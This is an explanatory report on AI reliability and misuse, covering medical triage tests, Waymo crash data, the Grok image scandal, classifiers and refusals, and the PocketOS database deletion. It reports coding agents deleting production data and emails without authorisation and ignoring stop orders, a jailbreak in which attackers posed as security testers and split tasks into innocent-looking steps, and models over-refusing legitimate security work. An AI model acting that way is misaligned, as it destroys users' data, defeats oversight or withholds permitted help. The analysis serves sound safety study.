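The calculation only works if the tests are independent and resemble real use. The hospital would learn much less from 3,000 rewordings of 30 cases than from 3,000 different patients.

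### Medical advice

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 descriptions of patients, two for each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each description and 960 responses. Three doctors had decided how urgent each case was.

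In cases where only one level of urgency was correct, ChatGPT Health chose it 93.0% of the time for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours, but only 48.4% for emergencies and 35.2% for patients who could stay at home. An average over all these cases would not show how often it missed an emergency.

The service missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses (52%), all involving four descriptions of two conditions. Of these 33 responses, 28 were about asthma attacks. One identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but concluded that this didn't prove immediate danger. The service missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about strokes and other textbook cases. The 52% figure is therefore good evidence of a dangerous gap, but not an estimate of how often the service misses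 emergencies in general.

The service also reacted to details that shouldn't have mattered. A link to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same description.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the test because it had required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They gave the original 60 descriptions to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original format, but in 50% when they received a more natural message and answered in their own words. In every one of those apparent misses, the model advised same-day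 care. Many of the answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further check turned out badly, and a test that ends after one message can't show what the patient would do next.

The answer format can determine whether a model recommends emergency care. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. These results make the 52% figure less certain, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it. Same-day care may also be too late for someone whose breathing is failing.

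Unlike written descriptions, real patients also have to decide what to mention and how to act on the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this in a trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. On their own, three language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without users would not have revealed the problem.

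Studies of AI triage in general practice are more reassuring. In those covered by the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, the tools underestimated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases, and no study reported a serious injury or death attributable to the AI. But the studies were too small to show that such harm is very rare. One had 877 patients, and even if none of them had been seriously harmed, a true rate of about 1 in 290 would still be plausible.

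### Driverless cars

The best evidence of reliable AI in a dangerous job comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often leave unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

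IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of about 4. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Its rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

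Waymo's own published figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes involving death or serious injury, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, but the method uses public crash reports that others can check and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Deaths alone are still too rare for a precise comparison, because at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

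These results don't apply to every road or every company. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports IIHS's complaint that patchy American data make crash rates hard to compare accurately.

A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had fully installed the fix by November 17. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after November 17, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed the fault.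 Finding it required checking how the cars behaved around school buses, and checking again after the update.

Researchers seldom study how long test results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers relevant to testing AI agents and found only 14 that mainly dealt with this question. An agent's behaviour can change when its developer updates the model, when it stores new memories, or when the people around it change how they work.

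### Stating the conditions and making the case

Waymo's record supports claims only about conditions like those in its data. Khlaaf proposes stating such limits for any AI system by describing its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to be used) under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enter and results leave, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake.

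For a hospital's symptom adviser, the description might cover adults who type new symptoms into the hospital's app in English while a nurse is available to take over. The hospital would need evidence for that use, and a high score on a medical exam wouldn't be enough. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

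Such limits are harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a driverless taxi, which can use its location to reject trips outside its mapped area. A chatbot that advises on symptoms can't exclude emergencies in advance, because it has no sign of one until a patient describes it. Ramaswamy and colleagues make the same point about ChatGPT Health, which people will consult in emergencies whatever OpenAI intended. The domain of such a chatbot therefore has to include recognising emergencies and referring patients for urgent care.

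A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and treats crash rates as a later check. Part of one for the symptom adviser might look like this:

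| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser sends people with emergencies to hospital | It missed none of 3,000 independent and realistic emergencies | The cases were mostly textbook ones |
| It passes cases outside its limits to a nurse | Testers posed as children, or left out important symptoms | Real users are vaguer than the testers |
| The nurses correct its mistakes | Nurses caught deliberate errors in a trial | They had more time in the trial than they have at work |
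| The evidence is still valid | The hospital repeats the tests after each update and investigates missed emergencies | The developer changes the model without telling the hospital |

Setting out the argument like this lets an outsider see which claim is weakest. But the company that wants to sell or use the system usually writes the safety case, and it may look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer with the knowledge and the power to reject it.

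### People as a safeguard

Rabanser and colleagues think moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, because a programmer checks its work. A customer-service chatbot often has no such check. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and he bought a full-price ticket. The airline refused him a refund, and a tribunal later ordered it to pay damages.

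If a system makes a mistake in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of its mistakes, only 0.5% of cases end in an error. That result depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which deployers rarely measure. Khlaaf also warns that companies can use a "human in the loop" to shift accountability without saying what the person is supposed to do.

Lawyers have missed errors that they could have found in minutes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its wrong answer. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases involving material that AI had invented. His count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate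 documents.

Specialised tools reduce false answers but do not eliminate them. In tests run in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of responses from legal research products that look up real documents before answering. A lawyer who uses such a tool still has to read the decisions it cites, which takes up some of the time it saves.

A human check adds little if the person is likely to make the same mistake as the system. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed. Facial recognition software had matched his licence photo to a blurry image of the thief. Officers had then shown a set of photos to a security contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked Williams. Because the software searches for people who look alike, a person comparing the same faces may easily agree with it.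 Finding out where Williams was on the day of the theft would have been a more independent check.

Training doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Doctors who received correct advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment deferred to biased recommendations in much the same way.

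Doctors and AI can also work well together. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores, and one read most of the others. Normally, two radiologists read every image. According to the results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerged between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 under the usual procedure. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no worse, and it did, with 44% less reading work. Hospitals need this kind of evidence, from tests of doctors and the system together, before they rely on human review.

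Reviewers may lose skill if they come to depend on the system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

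## What can be done when the person causing harm is a legitimate user?

The more reliably a system does what people ask, the more useful it is to someone who wants to hurt others. That person may have every right to use it. Legitimate users, who have valid access and haven't got round any safeguard, cause harm in four main ways:

- They ask openly for something harmful and get it. In January 2026 users of the social network X only had to ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress a woman in a photo.
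- They use a lawful feature to hurt someone. A man might have an AI assistant write three polite messages a day to a former partner who has told him to stop. No single message looks harmful.
- They abuse access they hold through a job. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used a network of cameras that read license plates to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times.
- They harm themselves through careless use. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital paranoid and began to hallucinate. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had warned him.

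A user who defeats a safeguard is acting as an attacker, even with a paid account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The group split the work into innocent-looking steps and told the model that it was testing security for a legitimate company. The developer can respond to a jailbreak like this by making the safeguard harder to fool, but the people in the list above did not trick any safeguard.

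### Valid accounts and foreseeable misuse

Authentication establishes who a user is, and access control determines what that user may do. Both worked in Sedgwick, because the person searching was the police chief, who was allowed to search. Neither could establish why he was searching. Singhal illustrates this with a gun in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, because no unauthorised person can use it, but only laws, training and social norms restrain the owner.

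An employer can require a case number for each search, compare searches with the employee's current work, and have a second person approve the sensitive ones. If the recruitment assistant kept a log, a manager could notice a recruiter repeatedly opening a neighbour's file. These checks work because a job defines what normal use looks like. A public chatbot has no such standard, so its designer has to consider likely misuse before release.

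ISO/IEC's guide asks designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) turns that idea into a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not put a system on the market for that purpose. The ban also covers systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, if those systems lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

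The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of such images, so a sentence in the terms of service would hardly be enough. The law's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Companies also have to plan for easy ways around the safeguards, so "foreseeable misuse" in this law includes the simplest jailbreaks. The ban covers an organisation that uses a system only if the organisation sets out to make such material, not if the system produces some by accident.

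### The Grok affair

*EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed on the ban after worldwide outrage over Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and has built it into X. From late December 2025, users could take an ordinary photo someone had posted and tell Grok in a few words to undress the person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users did this to children too, and that some of the pictures showed children being physically harmed.

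Two groups tried to measure the scale. AI Forensics studied posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them, and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and about 23,000 appeared to show children. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum, but it is an estimate from a sample. Neither group established how many real people Grok had undressed without their consent.

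Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain, contacted X on January 5. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office said this merely turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on January 12.

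The larger change came on January 14, when xAI restricted image editing for all users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). According to Storey, X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Newswav reports that X also stopped users from generating such images, but only in countries where they are illegal.

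Users got these pictures with plain requests, so the main cause was not the "adversarial hacking" that Musk appeared to blame, which would have made this a security failure. X greatly restricted the feature within nine days of hearing from Ofcom.

Vergnolle blames weak preparation. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while it had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely tied to it, so X should have included Grok in its assessments. The European Commission is investigating and has not yet reached a decision.

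Britain has not reached a decision either. In February Ofcom explained that its powers over AI chatbots were limited, and in September it warned technology companies that they had only weeks to act against illegal intimate images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by October 14 the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it had made no finding against the company by then. The British data protection regulator has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

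### AI videos in the 2026 midterms

Few people defend the Grok pictures. Political videos are harder to judge, because many are legal and people disagree about how much harm they do. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

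*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the political video ads found to contain AI carried no notice of it. That figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that had found 220 such videos by October 11. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) explains that the group looks for press reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so it misses subtle uses and its totals are too low.

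Some of these ads only use AI to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, while others invent a candidate's words. Ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, vary in how much they invent. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one from the Republican Senate committee in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out posts that the real one wrote, so only the scene is invented. In another, from a conservative group, he rolls out a welcome mat at the border. He had called for a welcome mat and "a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. Misleading viewers in this way didn't require AI, since Talarico's critics had often cut the quotation in the same place. The campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave.

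Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. The federal government and many states don't require labels on AI ads, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Oregon does require disclosure, and OPB (2026) reports that the state is investigating a losing congressional candidate in a test of its law.

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI, and that others may stop believing anything. Both effects are plausible, but the spending figures don't show that either occurred. Tuquero notes that similar fears about the 2024 election proved exaggerated. These effects are also hard to study. According to NYU CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, researchers at New York University had to look through ads by hand because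 the platforms' data didn't record which ones had AI labels.

A developer could refuse to make any realistic video of a living politician. This would stop the crayon ad, but also satire and harmless uses. Marking the output as AI-generated restricts speech less. When the governor of Texas posted a picture of Talarico as a woman, Google's Gemini identified most or all of it as made or edited with Google AI. A mark helps people who check where a picture came from, but most voters probably won't check.

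### Product limits, refusals and classifiers

X's January 14 change was a product limit, which removes an ability from everyone. The company doesn't have to guess what any user wants, but it also takes the feature away from honest users, such as a shop that wants to show its swimwear on a consenting model.

Refusal training is more selective, because the model can let honest requests through. But the model has only the information the user gives it, and the user can go elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later returned for help with reports on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway.

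A classifier is a separate program that looks for harmful requests or answers. Even a very accurate one produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
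| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, checking them all will take about 840 hours. In general, if *b* is the base rate of harmful requests, *t* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

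Catching every harmful request would add only one true alarm. Lowering *f* from 1% to 0.01% would cut the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100, and about half of all alarms would then be real. Developers have made progress in lowering *f*. Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in early 2025, and a version from January 2026 refused 0.05% of it. If all of those refusals were mistakes, the newer version would still refuse 500 harmless requests in every million.

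Low base rates don't excuse what happened with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about 0.5% of Grok's images appeared to show sexualised children, 50 times the base rate in the example. At that rate, about a third of the same classifier's alarms would have been real. If it had flagged sexualised images of any kind, which were about 65% of the total, more than 99% of its alarms would have been real. Some of those images were lawful, so a filter would still have needed a rule about real people and consent.

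### Investigating accounts

A developer can reduce false alarms by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 users who send 20 each, and that 20 of those users send all the harmful requests, five each. If the developer investigates anyone with at least three flags, it will almost certainly catch all 20. An ordinary user has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of three false flags, so about 50 of them will be investigated too. Nearly 30% of the investigated accounts are real cases, compared with 1% of flagged requests.

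In practice, false flags don't fall on ordinary users at random, although this calculation assumes they do. A nurse who asks about overdoses or an engineer who studies malware will set off the classifier repeatedly. Investigators also have to read private conversations, so monitoring conflicts with privacy.

Developers publish some results of their efforts to find and stop misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier for this kind of activity. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in February 2024. It also sent 75,027 reports to the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation in the first half of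 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier. That increase probably reflects better detection, more users and new ways to upload images, as well as more abuse. The companies' published figures include only the misuse they found, so they can't show how much there is in total.

A suspended user may simply open another account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose conversations described violence. The company considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then found that the user had opened a second account. A lower threshold might have helped in this case, but OpenAI would also have reported many people to the police for writing fiction or venting anger, hardly any of whom would have been planning an attack.

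Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies that include verifying who is behind each advertisement. Verification should work fairly well against people who need to hide their identity, but it would have made no difference to Paxton's campaign, which released its ad under the candidate's own name.

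### What refusals cost honest users

Many harmful requests look the same as useful ones. A description of how a piece of malware spreads can help a criminal write a new version, or help a hospital protect its computers. Requests like this are called dual-use. Whether a model should refuse them depends on more than the chance that the user means harm. Let *p* be that chance, *H* the extra harm the answer would allow, and *B* the benefit that an honest user would lose. Refusing does more good than harm if:

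*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one user in 10,000 has bad intentions, refusing a request is justified only if the harm that user could do is at least 9,999 times the benefit to each of the others. Detailed help with a pandemic virus could easily meet that test, but an explanation of a well-known software flaw probably wouldn't. A request to undress a stranger in a photo hardly requires this comparison, because what the user is asking for is itself harmful.

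People who favour fewer refusals argue that *H* is small, since criminals can find the same facts in textbooks or use a model without safeguards. Their opponents reply that, unlike a textbook, a good model chooses the relevant facts, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes. Each argument can be right for some subjects, so a developer needs to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker in each subject.

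Early safety training often made models refuse because of a single word. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Newer models handle such questions much better, but they still refuse some legitimate professional requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a contest in which American students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

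Users who said they had permission for the work got more refusals. That is frustrating for an honest defender, but the group in Anthropic's November 2025 report made the same claim, and a model can't check it from the conversation alone.

Developers have responded in two main ways. The first is to train models to judge the safety of the answer instead of just deciding whether to refuse, which OpenAI began doing with GPT-5 in August 2025. Asked about a dangerous chemical reaction, the model might explain the principle and the precautions but leave out the quantities. OpenAI reported that this made the model both safer and more helpful on dual-use questions. The approach suits subjects where a general answer is still useful, but a defender who needs working code to test a fix may get little from it.

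The other response is to check the user outside the conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI began loosening restrictions on cybersecurity work for security professionals who verified their identity. This helps established companies most. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Verified professionals can also still misuse their access, as the police chief in Sedgwick did.

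## What goes wrong when an AI agent has more access than its task needs?

An AI agent with valid access can do serious damage even when nobody wants it to. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion

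The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing.
2. It ran into a problem with login credentials that didn't match.
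3. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
4. It searched for a token, which is a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
5. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

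The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete data.

Wiping the volume also deleted its backups, as Railway had warned in its documentation, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

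On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive helped to restore it within an hour. That hour must have started when he stepped in, because Crane had already waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery.

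Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for the design of its tokens, API and backups. In Railway's blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the API treated the request like any other with a valid token. He accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens made it too easy to choose one with more access than the work required. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

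Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a written confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and it can be plausible but false. The record of the request is much better evidence of what happened.

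The rule, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive "git commands", meaning commands to Git, a program for managing versions of code. The agent deleted the volume by sending a web request to Railway, which the wording didn't clearly cover. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes this as a general problem in which one group of people determines what a system can do, another writes the rules for it, and the rules seldom match what the system can do.

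### Access needed and access granted

The mistake is easier to analyse with sets. Let *N* be the set of actions a task needs, and *G* the set of actions the agent is able to take. Then:

excess access = *G* − *N*, the actions in *G* that are not in *N*

*G* includes everything the agent can reach, whether or not anyone meant to provide it. Nobody had decided to give the coding agent the domain token, but the token was in a file the agent could read.

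| | Access needed | Access granted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain token | Add and remove domains | Every operation on the Railway account | Deleting volumes, among many other things |
| The coding agent | Read and change the staging system | The staging system, plus everything the token allowed | Control of the production system |

The agent also lacked access it needed to finish the task properly, because its own credentials didn't work. It used its excess access to attempt a disastrous repair. Cutting an agent's permissions without checking what the task requires may therefore encourage it to look for a workaround.

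Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out for computer systems in 1975. In terms of the sets, it means making *G* as close to *N* as possible and emptying *G* when the task ends.

This protects against both accidents and attacks. Let *L*(*a*) be the loss that an action *a* would cause, and *q*(*a*) the chance that the agent takes it by mistake during a task. Then:

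expected loss from accidents = sum over *a* in *G* of *q*(*a*) × *L*(*a*)

worst loss from an attack = max over *a* in *G* of *L*(*a*)

Suppose deleting the production database would cost a company $1,000,000, and the agent does it by mistake once in 100,000 tasks. The expected loss from these mistakes is $10 per task. But an attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection can cause the $1,000,000 loss in a single task. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database eliminates both risks.

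Removing actions from *G* can never increase the maximum, and it will usually reduce the sum too, unless the agent responds to a blocked action by trying something worse. The theft from Binance, where the hackers benefited from an overly broad permission, is an example of the loss an attacker can cause with excess access.

### Which control would have saved the data?

Several controls could have helped PocketOS, though some only under certain conditions. Someone who had stolen the domain token would have faced many of the same obstacles as the agent.

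| Control | Would it have saved PocketOS's data? | Would it help against a thief with the token? |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can only change domains | Yes, because the API would have refused the deletion | Yes, though the thief could still redirect the company's domains |
| A token for one environment | Only if that environment wasn't production | It would protect the other environments |
| A token that expires after an hour | Yes, if it had expired before the agent found it | Yes, if the thief tried to use it too late |
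| Production credentials kept where the agent can't read them | Yes | No, but it would make the token harder to steal |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Yes, if the person noticed what the request was | Yes, unless the thief controlled that channel too |
| Deletion that takes effect after 48 hours | Yes, if someone cancelled it in time | Yes, if someone noticed and the thief couldn't skip the delay |
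| Backups with separate credentials | Yes, apart from changes since the last backup | Yes, with the same loss |

The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that project tokens can be restricted to one environment. A fourth option lets outside apps request specific permissions. The domain token covered the whole account, the widest option.

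Abdelwahab's account contradicts Crane's on restricting tokens by environment, but it doesn't fully answer Crane's complaint. It doesn't suggest that an ordinary token could be restricted to changing domains. If PocketOS used the token for its live websites, as seems likely, the token would have needed access to production, so even a token restricted to production could have deleted the production volume.

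Customers had apparently not found the existing options easy to use. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one reply called the scope of the tokens "pretty dangerous", and another expressed a wish for keys with narrower permissions.

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, and the agent assumed that a deletion in staging wouldn't affect production. But the same token worked in both, so the separation offered little protection. It would be safer to run the agent on an isolated machine that holds only staging credentials, where it couldn't reach production even if it misread the task.

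Confirmation works only if the agent can't provide it. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent could type it too. He also suggests emailing or texting a person, which is better if the agent can't read that person's messages.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a forgotten token stays dangerous. Abdelwahab describes the domain token as long-lived. If it had expired when PocketOS finished changing its domains, the agent couldn't have used it. But expiry doesn't limit what someone can do with a token while it works, and almost any token would last longer than the nine seconds the agent took. Renewing credentials for unattended jobs also takes the owner extra work.

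Railway now applies its website's existing 48-hour delay to its API, and also delays the deletion of backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway had always kept additional disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Backups hidden from customers can prevent permanent loss, but these couldn't help the rental firms on Saturday morning.

Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a server designed for agents. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or at the wrong time, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that an agent can't "go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools.

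### How often agents overstep

In February 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Yue said her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and that her instruction was lost as a result. The agent only needed permission to read her email to make suggestions. Without permission to delete, it couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

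*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions. It uses a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, which was built from 44 real cases and has 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task comes with the user's instruction, a description of what would count as completing it, and the actions that would go beyond it.

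In one test task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent read an online forum but not post there. An agent given this task published sensitive code in a forum reply, then gave the user the correct fix.

The researchers deliberately gave agents tasks they could finish without overstepping, but used no access controls to stop them from overstepping. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

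The researchers built the benchmark from situations where agents had already gone wrong, so we can't conclude that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

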